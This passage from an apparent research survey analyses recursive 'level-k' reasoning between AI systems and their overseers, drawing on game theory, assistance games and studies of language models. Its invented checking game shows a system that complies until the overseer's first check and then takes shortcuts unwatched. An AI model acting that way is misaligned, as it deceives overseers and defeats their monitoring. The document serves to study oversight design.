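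The opponent's precautions can also limit the gain from an extra level. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023) simulates a seller who tries to work out what a buyer wants. If the seller is naive, a buyer one level deeper can mislead it about the buyer's preferences. A seller one level deeper than that buyer becomes so sceptical that it prices conservatively whatever the buyer does. A still deeper buyer then has little left to exploit and behaves much like the first deceptive buyer.

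An extra level may still be worth adding when it gains little. When Devaine and colleagues let the more successful types multiply over simulated generations, competition eventually eliminated all but the deepest. Their model has no penalty for computation, so even a tiny advantage is eventually enough to prevail. For an overseer, each extra level multiplies the number of planning problems to solve, which a tiny advantage may not justify. In a game that rewarded coordination, levels beyond 3 brought no further gain even without a computation penalty, and selection settled on a mixture of levels 2 and 3.

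### Two learning methods with levels built in

The agents in these simulations know the rules and the payoffs. Around 2020, machine learning researchers built levels into agents that have to learn more of the game for themselves. One such method, GR2, trains against a mixture of lower levels, as described earlier. *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning* proves that GR2's nested reasoning has an equilibrium and that learning converges in two-player one-shot games under mild conditions. It also proves that if the players use fixed actions and one level reaches a Nash equilibrium, every higher level stays there, so more depth then adds only computation.

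A further result is that higher levels weakly dominate lower ones. The training rule derived from it compares only an agent's actions at level k and level k − 2 against an opponent at level k − 1. This comparison doesn't rule out cases like the four-level cycle in the checking game, where a level-4 overseer does worse against a level-2 system than a level-2 overseer does.

The experiments covered only levels 1 to 3. In one, ten agents tried to guess 0.7 times the group's average, and the equilibrium was 0. Agents at levels 1, 2 and 3 ended at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0. An older method that also reasons at level 1 ended at 9.8. The gap between the two level-1 methods was much larger than the gaps between levels, so most of the improvement over the older method must have come from other features of the design. The higher levels were also approximations. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers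 replaced the random choices of the simulated lower levels with fixed ones and reused the same learned parameters at different levels.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *R2-B2*, studied agents that don't know their payoffs and can only discover them by trying actions, each at some expense. They measure success by *regret*, the payoff an agent missed by not playing the single best action, judged in hindsight, in every round. If an agent at level 2 or higher is exactly one level above the other, then with high probability its regret R after T rounds satisfies

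R ≤ √(C · T · β · γ).

C is a constant that depends on the noise in the payoffs, β reflects how much the agent explores, and γ is the most that T rounds can reveal about the payoffs. Under standard assumptions about how smoothly payoffs vary, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The level k doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same at level 7 against level 6 as at level 2 against level 1. A level-1 agent that knows the other's level-0 strategy also gets the same bound on its expected regret. Each added level still requires another optimisation in every round.

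Dai and colleagues tested this on attacks against image classifiers. The attacker alters an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and the defender alters it again to prevent this. The figures are the average number of successful attacks in 150 rounds.

| Attacker's level | Defender's level | Handwritten digit | Colour photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 70.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 12.8 | 113.1 |
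| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 70.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 54.0 |

Either side benefits from being one level ahead. But an attacker at level 2 does about as well against a level-1 defender as an attacker at level 0 does against a level-0 defender, even though both sides are reasoning more. The table uses one image of each kind, chosen to show the effects clearly, though Dai and colleagues report consistent results for other images.

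One level of prediction was often enough against an attacker that ignored the defender. A level-1 defender blocked every attack on 53 of the 70 photographs on which an existing attack method had succeeded without it.

### Acting on what the other believes

A level-1 agent assumes that the other agent predicts nobody, so it sees no beliefs about itself to influence. A level-2 agent knows that the other is watching and drawing conclusions, so it can choose an action partly to influence what the other concludes.

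The checking game shows the difference, with invented numbers as before. Suppose a level-1 overseer thinks the system acts out of habit over a thirty-step task. It assigns an 80% probability to the system always complying and 20% to it always taking shortcuts. At a 20% probability of a shortcut, checking and not checking have the same expected payoff, so the overseer checks each step with a probability of 20%. After one check, it is certain which kind of system it has, so it never checks again if it found compliance and checks every remaining step if it found a shortcut.

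A level-1 system accounts only for the overseer's 20% check rate. A shortcut has an expected payoff of 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the system takes one at every step until the overseer catches it, after about four unnoticed shortcuts. The overseer loses about 46 over the whole task.

A level-2 system also considers what the overseer would learn from a check. With m steps left after the present one, complying gives up 0.2 but brings a 20% chance of a check, after which the overseer would leave the remaining m steps unwatched, each worth 1 to the system. Complying is better by 0.2m − 0.2, so the system complies whenever more than one step remains afterwards. Once it has been checked, it takes shortcuts to the end. The overseer loses about 126, compared with 30 if it had checked every step. The system must also value future rewards to behave this way, since one that counts only the present reward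 would take the shortcut for the extra 0.2. If the overseer were committed to the 26% random check rate described earlier, the system would gain nothing by creating a good impression, because later checks wouldn't depend on what earlier ones had found.

Influencing others in this way need not be deceptive. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, May 2026) presents a method for games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where two of the five players are spies. The learning agent estimates how likely each observer thinks each role is. It uses Bayes' rule to update this estimate as it acts and to project it several steps ahead, then adjusts its policy towards whichever beliefs bring the most reward. It can hide its role from enemies while revealing it to allies.

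The agent's estimate of an observer's beliefs may be wrong, because the agent doesn't know exactly what the observer sees. Sane and colleagues bound the damage. Let ε be the largest error, at any step and for any role, in the logarithm of the probability that the observer would give to the agent's action. If the agent starts with the right estimate, then after k updates the errors in the observer's probabilities, added up over all roles, come to at most

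2kε.

With two roles, each probability is off by at most kε, where k is the number of future updates. Increasing k extends the horizon without changing the agent's level. An ε of 0.1 allows an error of up to 10 percentage points after one update, 30 after three and 50 after five, at which point the estimate may be useless. The corresponding bound on the error in the training signal can grow with the square of k, and it becomes much looser when the observer is nearly certain about a role.

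The results fit the bound, though loosely. In a visually complicated game of rescue and pursuit, the agent won 18.5% of games when it looked one update ahead, 20.5% when it looked three ahead and 6.6% when it looked five ahead. The standard error on the 20.5% figure is 13.8 points, so the results don't show that three updates are best. The Avalon results are better evidence that accuracy matters. An agent that assumed every observer saw what it saw won 42.3% of games with three updates, while one that learned a separate model of each observer won 55.7% with one. All these opponents had trained alongside the agent, so nobody knows how well it would influence opponents it hadn't trained with.

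### How errors compound from level to level

The bound by Sane and colleagues concerns errors that build up over future steps. Errors also build up over levels at a single step, because each prediction uses the one below it. The checking game is a bad case for this because each side's best action depends entirely on what it expects the other to do. A wrong prediction at one level therefore makes the next one wrong too, unless a second error reverses it.

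Suppose that each step of the chain is right with probability r, independently of the others. The prediction at level k is right if the one below was right and the new step is right, or if both were wrong. Writing Pₖ for the probability that it is right,

Pₖ = r · Pₖ₋₁ + (1 − r)(1 − Pₖ₋₁).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives Pₖ − ½ = (2r − 1)(Pₖ₋₁ − ½), so each level multiplies the advantage over a coin toss by 2r − 1. A chain with no steps contains no errors, so P₀ = 1, and therefore

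Pₖ = (1 + (2r − 1)ᵏ) / 2.

| Level | Right, if each step is 90% reliable | Right, if errors can't cancel | Step reliability needed to be right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 76% | 73% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 70% | 66% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 66% | 59% | 95.1% |

The last column matters because the overseer should check when the risk of a shortcut exceeds 20%. Suppose it thought compliance and a shortcut equally likely before it made its prediction, and the chain now predicts compliance. The remaining risk is 10% at level 1 and 18% at level 2, so the overseer can skip the check. At level 3 the risk is 24%, so it should check. It would also check if the chain predicted a shortcut. With steps that are 90% reliable, then, an overseer at level 3 or above checks whatever it predicts, so the prediction doesn't affect its decision.

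The formula holds only if each step has exactly two possible answers, a wrong answer at one level reverses the answer at the next, and the steps are equally reliable and fail independently. Independence is doubtful in practice, because an overseer that misjudges the system's payoffs will repeat the mistake at every step where it predicts the system's choice. The other side must also reason at the assumed level, or even a flawless calculation can give the wrong answer.

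Errors matter less in other games. In the altered checking game, checking is better for the overseer whatever the system does, so a mistake at a lower level doesn't change the overseer's answer. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, each level shrinks the error it inherits by a third. If each level adds an error of at most 1, the total never exceeds 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3, however many levels there are.

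In their image experiments, Dai and colleagues used a sample of the opponent's possible level-0 actions to estimate the level-1 response, because calculating it exactly would have meant averaging over all of them. They suggest that the resulting error carried over into level 2 and may explain why level 2 had a smaller advantage in these experiments. Larger samples improved the results but needed more computation.

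### Watching instead of deriving

An agent that plays long enough can avoid most of the levels of mutual prediction by counting how often the other agent takes each action. Albrecht and Stone trace this approach to "fictitious play", proposed in 1951, in which each player assumes that the other's strategy matches the frequencies of the other's past actions.

Suppose the system takes shortcuts out of habit, at either 10% or 30% of steps, and the overseer thinks both rates are equally likely. The overseer reads some steps at random and picks the rate that fits better. It is right 79% of the time after reading ten steps, 88% after twenty, and about 93% after thirty. Its accuracy is higher than the level-2 chain's 82% after twenty steps, and higher than even level 1's after thirty, although the comparison is rough because the two methods answer slightly different questions. An overseer who checks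 26% of steps needs a total of about 77 steps to see twenty. In a single thirty-step task it sees about eight, so early on it still has to rely on reasoning or on records from earlier tasks.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, February 2026) describes agents that play a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. These agents have no built-in levels of reasoning, whereas GR2 and R2-B2 fix the form of the nested reasoning in advance. Half of their training games were against other learning agents and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies. The agents were not told which opponent they faced, but they learned to identify it from its moves and adapt to it within a single game.

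This ability made the agents vulnerable to extortion. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to steer it into cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. Agents that were told whom they were facing, or that met only other learners, settled into mutual defection. The result comes from small networks in a game with two actions, so it may not carry over to language models or to oversight, where the developer doesn't always want the system and the overseer to cooperate.

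An overseer who learns from a system's behaviour is also adapting, and the system can mislead the overseer. In the earlier example, a system that complied until the first check, about five steps on average, could then take about 25 shortcuts unwatched. Observed frequencies describe a system that keeps behaving the same way, so they are least reliable when the system is predicting the overseer. A deeper model is most valuable in that case, but it can lead to wrong predictions when the system is simpler. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates a level-3 agent that does well against a level-2 opponent but mistakes a level-0 opponent for a strategic one. The agent then behaves as if helpless, although it could easily have planned around the level-0 opponent's behaviour.

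De Weerd and colleagues built agents that combine the two approaches by making predictions at several depths and using the opponent's moves to decide which to trust. Confidence in every depth beyond simple counting starts at zero. With a learning speed of 0.3, three correct predictions in a row that no shallower reasoning had matched raise it to 66%, and one wrong prediction then cuts it to 46%. An overseer could update its confidence in each depth the same way, but only from the steps it checks.

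## How many levels are needed when the system is trying to help

In the checking game, the system gains from shortcuts that hurt the overseer. A coding agent may instead have exactly the same goals as its user but not know what they are. The user then has a reason to act in ways that make her goals clear, and the agent has a reason to interpret her actions as attempts to do so. Each still predicts the other, but a correct prediction now helps both.

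### A game in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and learns more by watching the person.

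In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

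Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that doing a task expertly is not always the best way to teach a robot that expects expert demonstrations. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and the robot then makes 90 staples worth 45.9. If she makes one of each item instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

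In the level-k count, the person who ignores the robot is at level 0, the robot that learns from her is at level 1, and the person who teaches that robot is at level 2. A level-3 robot would realise that "one of each" now covers a range of values around 0.5, but it would still make 50 of each and respond to the other two demonstrations as before, so further levels would not change what either of them does. The robot needs only one level here because the person adapts to it.

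### Two goals and three demonstrations

In other cases a level-3 system acts differently from a level-1 system. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) names the first four levels. A *literal* human (level 0) simply pursues her goal well, and a *literal* robot (level 1) infers her goal by assuming that she does. A *pedagogic* human (level 2) acts so that the literal robot will understand her, and a *pedagogic* robot (level 3) expects her to do so. Other researchers call the level-3 robot *pragmatic*, after the way listeners work out what a speaker means.

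Suppose a developer wants a program to be either faster or easier to read, and the agent considers the two goals equally likely. She makes one edit herself, and the agent has to guess her goal from it. In this invented example, the developer is literal, meaning she makes whichever edit seems useful.

| | Tunes a loop by hand | Removes a needless calculation | Simplifies a function |
|---|---|---|---|
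| Wants speed | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Wants readability | 0% | 40% | 60% |

One version of Milli and Dragan's model builds the higher levels by alternating two rules:

- the agent's probability for a goal, given an edit, is proportional to how often a developer with that goal makes the edit;
- the next developer makes each edit in proportion to the probability that the agent would then give to her true goal.

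If the developer removes a needless calculation, the level-1 agent puts 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56%, on speed. A level-2 developer who wants speed knows that the three edits would lead this agent to put 100%, 56% and 33% on speed. She chooses each edit in proportion to these percentages, so her new probabilities are 53%, 29% and 18%. A level-2 developer who wants readability happens to keep her old probabilities. If the level-3 agent sees the developer remove the needless calculation, it puts 29 / (29 + 40), or 42%, on speed. The best guess changes from speed to readability because a developer who wanted speed and wanted to be understood would probably have tuned the loop.

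| | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of speed after she tunes a loop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probability of speed after she removes a calculation | 56% | 42% | 38% | 33% |
| Probability of speed after she simplifies a function | 33% | 23% | 19% | 17% |
| Correct guesses, if she is one level below the agent | 65% | 76% | 80% | 83% |

The agent's best guess changes only once, between levels 1 and 3. All the later gains come from the developer, who tunes the loop more and more often when she wants speed. Milli and Dragan cite a proof that this recursion always converges when the goals and demonstrations are discrete. In the checking game, by contrast, the actions kept cycling.

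### Assuming the wrong human level

The agent usually can't tell whether the developer is trying to teach it. In the example, it guesses correctly this often:

| | Literal agent (level 1) | Pragmatic agent (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal developer (level 0) | 65% | 60% |
| Pedagogic developer (level 2) | 71% | 76% |

A pragmatic agent with a literal developer does worst, because it reads hints into edits that contain none. Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs have this ranking, apart from possible ties, in every game where both sides receive the same payoff:

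1. The pragmatic agent plays a best response to the pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with her as the literal agent does (76% against 71%).
2. The pedagogic person has adjusted her behaviour to help the literal agent, so that agent does at least as well with her as with a literal person (71% against 65%).
3. The literal agent plays a best response to the literal person, so it does at least as well with her as the pragmatic agent does (65% against 60%).

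The person can teach imperfectly, as long as she does at least as well with the literal agent as she did before she started teaching.

Milli and Dragan conclude that literal interpretation is the safer assumption. They are right about the worst case, which is 65% for the literal agent and 60% for the pragmatic one. But the theorem only ranks the results and doesn't measure how much each mistake loses. In the example, either wrong assumption loses about 5 percentage points compared with the right one. An agent that can't influence how the developer behaves should therefore be literal only if it thinks the chance of a literal developer is above about 51%, and it needs evidence about people to estimate that chance.

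Milli and Dragan looked for that evidence in an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or cost 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible sets of rewards. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch their path and that the learner's later points would be added to their own.

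As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the literal group than a literal robot did with the teaching group. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one even with the teaching group, though the difference was not significant. In simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one.

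Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group hardly taught. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the group better than the literal model did. Simulating that mixture reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy by about ten points, to 90%, and barely affected the literal robot's. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in that simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

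A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily solve this. A blend of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teaching group's moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used the blend inferred their goals no better. Milli and Dragan illustrate how this can happen with an example that has two goals, three possible actions and nine observations. One action is ambiguous, and in the data it comes from goal 2 twice as often as from goal 1. The first model assigns it the same probability under both goals. The second has the right ratio, but only because its probability for the ambiguous action under goal 2 is too high. The first model predicts behavior better, making the observed actions four times as probable, yet the second gives a higher probability to the true goals, 0.148 against 0.125 (the paper misprints one exponent, but the data give these figures). An overseer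 or a system that selects its model of the other side by predictive accuracy alone could therefore choose the one that is worse at inferring goals.

### Solving for the end of the chain

A designer can look for the point where adding more levels would change nothing, instead of choosing a level. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) compute a rule for how the person acts and a matching rule for how the robot interprets her. The person's choices follow the quantal response rule described earlier, with β in place of λ. The payoff in that rule is Q, the reward the team can expect after an action, taking into account what the robot will learn from it. The robot uses the same rule to infer the person's goal from her action. Q depends on the robot's interpretation and the interpretation depends on Q, so the method solves for both together, working backwards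 from the last step.

In a simulated kitchen, the person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. She does nothing for one turn. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions still believes she wants salad. With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal pair. When the person made many more mistakes (β = 1), the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

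These simulated people behaved just as their robots assumed. The results therefore measure what the team gains when both sides reason more deeply, and don't cover the mismatches Milli and Dragan studied. The method also assumes the person can tell what the robot currently believes.

There may also be several equilibria. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who has a blue and a red button and wants the robot to fetch a blue or a red object. The person could press the button that matches the object or the one that doesn't, and either convention works if both sides expect it. Adding levels can't settle which convention to use, because every higher level inherits the one the level-0 person follows, such as pressing the matching button.

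### One leads and the other follows

Shared goals don't guarantee that a chain settles. Suppose two cooks have to make the same dish without talking, and one usually makes soup while the other usually makes salad. At level 1, each switches to the other's usual dish, so they still don't match. At level 2, each expects the other to switch, so each makes their own usual dish and they fail to match again. The same happens at every higher level if both cooks are at the same level, though they always match if they are exactly one level apart.

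*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for a problem of this kind. In its version of the cooking game Overcooked, a team must complete one of three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from each player's side of the kitchen. The level-0 players are hand-written scripts that each pursue one recipe. Level-1 agents train with these scripts, and a level-2 agent trains with a set of level-1 agents whose policies are fixed.

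The level-1 agents learned to wait, committing to a recipe after the script did in 85.5% of episodes. Waiting works well with a script but risks deadlock when both players do it. The level-2 agent learned to go first and committed before its level-1 partner in 79.6% of episodes.

Biswas and colleagues also trained five existing agent designs, both with scripts only and with nested training. With level-1 partners that the agents had never met, the six designs succeeded in 35% to 63% of episodes after script-only training and in 68% to 92% after nested training. Every design improved, and the improvement was significant for four of them in tests across partners. But the test partners had exactly the level that nested training prepares agents for, so these results are only weak evidence of how many levels a system needs with people.

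In a more informative study, 25 people each played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, an existing method. Teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. NestRL's success rate also rose during a round, while PACE's stayed flat. In the simulations, PACE with nested training did as well as NestRL, so the training probably matters more than the agent's design.

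Training in stages also avoids private conventions like the reversed buttons. Agents that learned together succeeded every time with their training partners, but only 18.75% of the time with partners from other training runs. The nested agents' success rate dropped by between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points. Biswas and colleagues prove that no arbitrary signalling convention can arise if the scripts contain none, the lower levels stay fixed, and each new agent learns to play optimally with each of at least two partners. The last condition is demanding, and NestRL may not meet it, since it succeeded 82% of the time with unfamiliar partners.

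The study trained agents only up to level 2 because cognitive science supports modeling people with limited recursion. It shows that a second level helps but does not test whether a third would.

### What the person thinks the system knows

A system may also need to predict what a person believes about it. If a user wrongly thinks the system has understood, she may stop teaching it too soon. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) describes a learner that checks for this mistake.

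In the task, a person teaches a learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards vary in colour, fill, number and shape, with three values for each. A rule might put red cards in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either, and there are 24 such rules. The person places one card at a time, the learner comments after each, and the person ends the session when she believes the learner knows the rule.

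The learner accounts for two habits that teachers tend to have. People tend to choose typical examples, so a teacher may keep placing red and blue cards and never rule out that shape is what matters. People also tend to notice evidence for what they already believe, so the teacher may read the learner's comments as confirmation. The learner compares what it has learned with what the teacher probably thinks it has learned. When the two differ, it tells her what she seems to be teaching and which alternative she hasn't ruled out.

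This learner is at level 3 in the level-k count because it models a teacher who models a learner that takes the cards at face value. Callaghan and colleagues point out that a level-2 learner would add nothing in this task, because it would represent only the teacher's belief about the rule, and the teacher always knows the rule.

They compared it with two level-1 learners that commented only on the rule. To keep the comparison fair, one could make two comments whenever the level-3 model would have, and the other could make two at random times. Thirty people each taught all three learners. People chose significantly more informative cards, relative to the best card available at that point, after two comments from the level-3 learner than after two from either of the others. They also rated its feedback more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

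The practical gains were small. With the higher-level learner, people placed fewer cards before ending successfully than with the first of the level-1 learners, but the overall test across all three learners narrowly missed significance. Sessions were no quicker, and people were no more confident that the learner had understood. Many found the three hard to tell apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task may have been too easy to show the full benefit. The system kept the computation manageable by using its extra levels only to choose what to tell the person, without solving the full planning problem.

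### When more autonomy can't harm the person

For some decisions, the right incentives can replace deep prediction. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a system that either acts on its own or asks at each step, while a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the system asks and she chose to oversee.

Their main result needs two conditions. The first is that the interaction forms a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, a single function Φ, the potential, tracks both sides' incentives. Whenever one side changes its policy and the other doesn't, the value to the side that changed rises or falls by exactly as much as Φ. The two values therefore have the form

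V(system) = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's policy,

V(person) = Φ + a term that depends only on the system's policy.

The second condition is that the person's separate term doesn't fall when the system stops asking, which means she gains nothing from being asked beyond what Φ already includes.

Suppose the system switches from asking to acting in one situation, the person keeps her policy, and the system is no worse off. The system's separate term hasn't changed, so Φ can't have fallen. By the second condition, the person's separate term hasn't fallen either, so she is no worse off. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give both sides the same reward, and then the result is obvious.

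Under these conditions, the system needs only level 1 prediction: to compare acting with asking, it has to estimate how the person will respond if it asks. It doesn't need to work out what she thinks about it, and she doesn't need to predict the system to be safe from this particular change. However, the designer has to establish the conditions beforehand, and the guarantee doesn't cover the effects of later changes to the person's own policy, such as overseeing less because the system seems confident.

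The checking game fails the first condition because of its four-level cycle. Each switch benefits the side that makes it, with gains of 1, 4, 3 and 1 around the cycle. A potential would therefore have to rise by 9 over the cycle and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

### If the goals differ slightly

Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds when the person's and the system's goals differ slightly. Suppose their payoffs never differ by more than ε, and each side responds according to its own payoff. Repeating the three steps then shows that a literal system with a pedagogic person can do at most 2ε worse than a pragmatic system with a literal person. In the developer example, the gap between those two pairs is about 11 points, so the order holds as long as the payoffs differ by less than about 5.5 points.

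In the paperclip game, a small difference between the robot's goal and the person's doesn't affect the robot's behaviour until it passes a threshold. Suppose the robot privately gains a bonus for each staple. After seeing the person make one paperclip and one staple, it expects θ to be 0.5, so before the bonus, 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 staples are worth 45. Making 90 staples earns it 40 more bonuses, so its behaviour changes only if the bonus exceeds 0.125. It then makes 90 staples whether the person makes two staples or one of each, so she no longer has a reason to make one of each when θ is just below 0.5.

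Overman and Bayati give two bounds for their own result. If the total values to the person and the system never differ by more than δ, then a switch to autonomy that gains the system more than 2δ also benefits the person. Alternatively, suppose each side's reward at every step is a shared amount plus a private part of at most κ in either direction. A switch that doesn't hurt the system can then lower the person's value by at most

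4κ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1, the bound is 4 if γ is 0.9 and 40 if γ is 0.99. On the scale of the checking game, where an unchecked shortcut loses the overseer 5, a disagreement of that size at each step could matter little over a short task and a great deal over a long one.

Pragmatic interpretation depends more directly on shared goals, because it treats every action as an honest attempt to inform. A person has a reason to hide her goal if she expects the system to use what it learns against her wishes. A system that still assumes she is trying to teach it will draw the wrong conclusion more confidently than one that interprets her actions literally. None of the experiments with people described here tested this situation. Biswas and colleagues leave partly conflicting goals to future work.

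## How deeply people and current AI systems reason about others

The calculations so far assign each side a level. To use them, an overseer has to know which levels real people and AI systems reach. Researchers can't observe levels directly, so they infer them from choices. This works only in games where players at different levels make different choices.

### When a choice reveals a level

Zhang and Sarkar turn this into a condition. If aₖ is the action at level k in the chain of best responses, a game distinguishes levels up to K when

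aᵢ ≠ aⱼ for any two different levels i and j from 0 to K.

The simplified bargaining game from the first section fails this condition because levels 0 and 2 claim the same items. The checking game also fails it because its actions repeat every four levels. With the anchors used earlier, a single shortcut therefore fits levels 1, 2, 5, 6 and infinitely many others. No game with two actions can separate more than two levels in a single move. Zhang and Sarkar prove more generally that a game can separate no more levels than the number of different actions its chain visits. In their number-naming game, players can name any of 21 numbers, but the chain drops by two each time and visits only 11 of them, so the game separates levels 0 to 10.

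Several steps reveal more about a system's level of reasoning than a single step does. The level-1 system in the second section took most of its shortcuts after unchecked steps, while the level-0 system took them at a constant rate. A single shortcut is consistent with either system, but the pattern of shortcuts over a longer task would distinguish them.

The condition also assumes that the observer knows the anchor. The largest model in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* was Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, it guessed 44.4 at every randomness setting. That is less than one level of reasoning for a player who starts from 50, but a player who starts from 100, the top of the range, would reach 44.4 at level 2 by taking two-thirds twice.

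### How far people go

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had people play this guessing game. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, their first guesses averaged 36.7, with one cluster between about 22 and 33 and a smaller one at 50 and above. The average is weak evidence of any one person's level. It falls between the guesses for level 0 (50) and level 1 (33.3), but a group split equally between levels 0, 1 and 2 would have a similar average, 35.2.

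The same draft cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading language models guessed about 18, between levels 2 and 3. In a group like Nagel's, the winning number would be about 24.5, so a level-2 player, who guesses 22.2, would beat the models. A lower guess may show more reasoning, but it isn't necessarily a better prediction of what people will do.

The cognitive hierarchy model estimates how people are distributed across levels of reasoning. Camerer and colleagues suggested an average level of 1.5. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a lower range, which implies a very different population.

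| Average level | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.55 | 58% | 32% | 9% | 2% | under 1% |

In both rows, few people reason beyond level 3. But both estimates depend on the Poisson formula and on an assumed level 0, so researchers have looked for games that require fewer assumptions.

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, designed a game with an obvious level-0 choice. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount, and a player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player ignores the bonus and requests 20. A level-1 player requests 19, a level-2 player requests 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Almost all subjects showed at most three levels of reasoning. If they had played the game's equilibrium, half of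 the requests would have been for 16 or 15 (levels 4 and 5). Making the level-0 request more attractive did not lead people to reason further.

Ring games don't need the anchor. Each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and that of one neighbour. Suppose player 4 has an action that is best whatever the others do, and the experimenter changes which action that is. Player 3 has a reason to react only if they predict player 4's choice. Player 2 has a reason to react only if they predict that player 3 will react, and player 1 only if they predict that player 2 will. How far the reaction travels around the ring indicates how deeply people reason. Zhang and Sarkar credit this approach to Kneeland and report that people reach a depth of at most four in such games. Some other games give a higher limit. In one where workers can pay to reveal their productivity, about a quarter of players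 appear to be at level 4 or above.

These differences may come from the situation rather than from the people. Each further step of reasoning takes effort, so a person may take it only if enough money is at stake and the opponent seems likely to reason that far too. Economists have built a model on this idea, and experiments that varied the payoffs, the opponents, and what players believed about their opponents' beliefs supported it. Someone who makes a level-2 choice may therefore be able to reason further but see no reason to, so an experiment measures the depth people used rather than the most they can manage. A human overseer might reason one level deep about a change to a code comment and three levels deep about a change to the payment code.

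### Four language models and ten levels

Zhang and Sarkar used four games, chosen to distinguish more levels of reasoning than people use and to prevent a language model from simply recalling published solutions.

| Game | Rules | Choices from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Number naming | As in the first section | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Each player bids 0 to 10 and pays the bid. The higher bid wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6. | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
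| Demand game | Each player demands 1 to 20. If the total is at most 20, both get their demand. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its amount and the other nothing. | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
| Ring | Five players each name 1 to 20 and receive that amount, plus 10 for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, or plus 3 for naming exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

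In the first three games, a model could work out one step and then repeat it without reasoning about the other players. That shortcut fails in the ring, where a model that kept subtracting 3 would name 8 at level 4 instead of the best response, 18.

In one condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level, from 0 to 9. The right answer was the best response to that opponent, so the model had to reason at levels 1 to 10. In the other condition, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to work out what to expect. The researchers ran each combination of model, game, level and condition 20 times. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the prompt stated the level and then when the model had to infer it from the clearest of three kinds of history.

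| | Number naming | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
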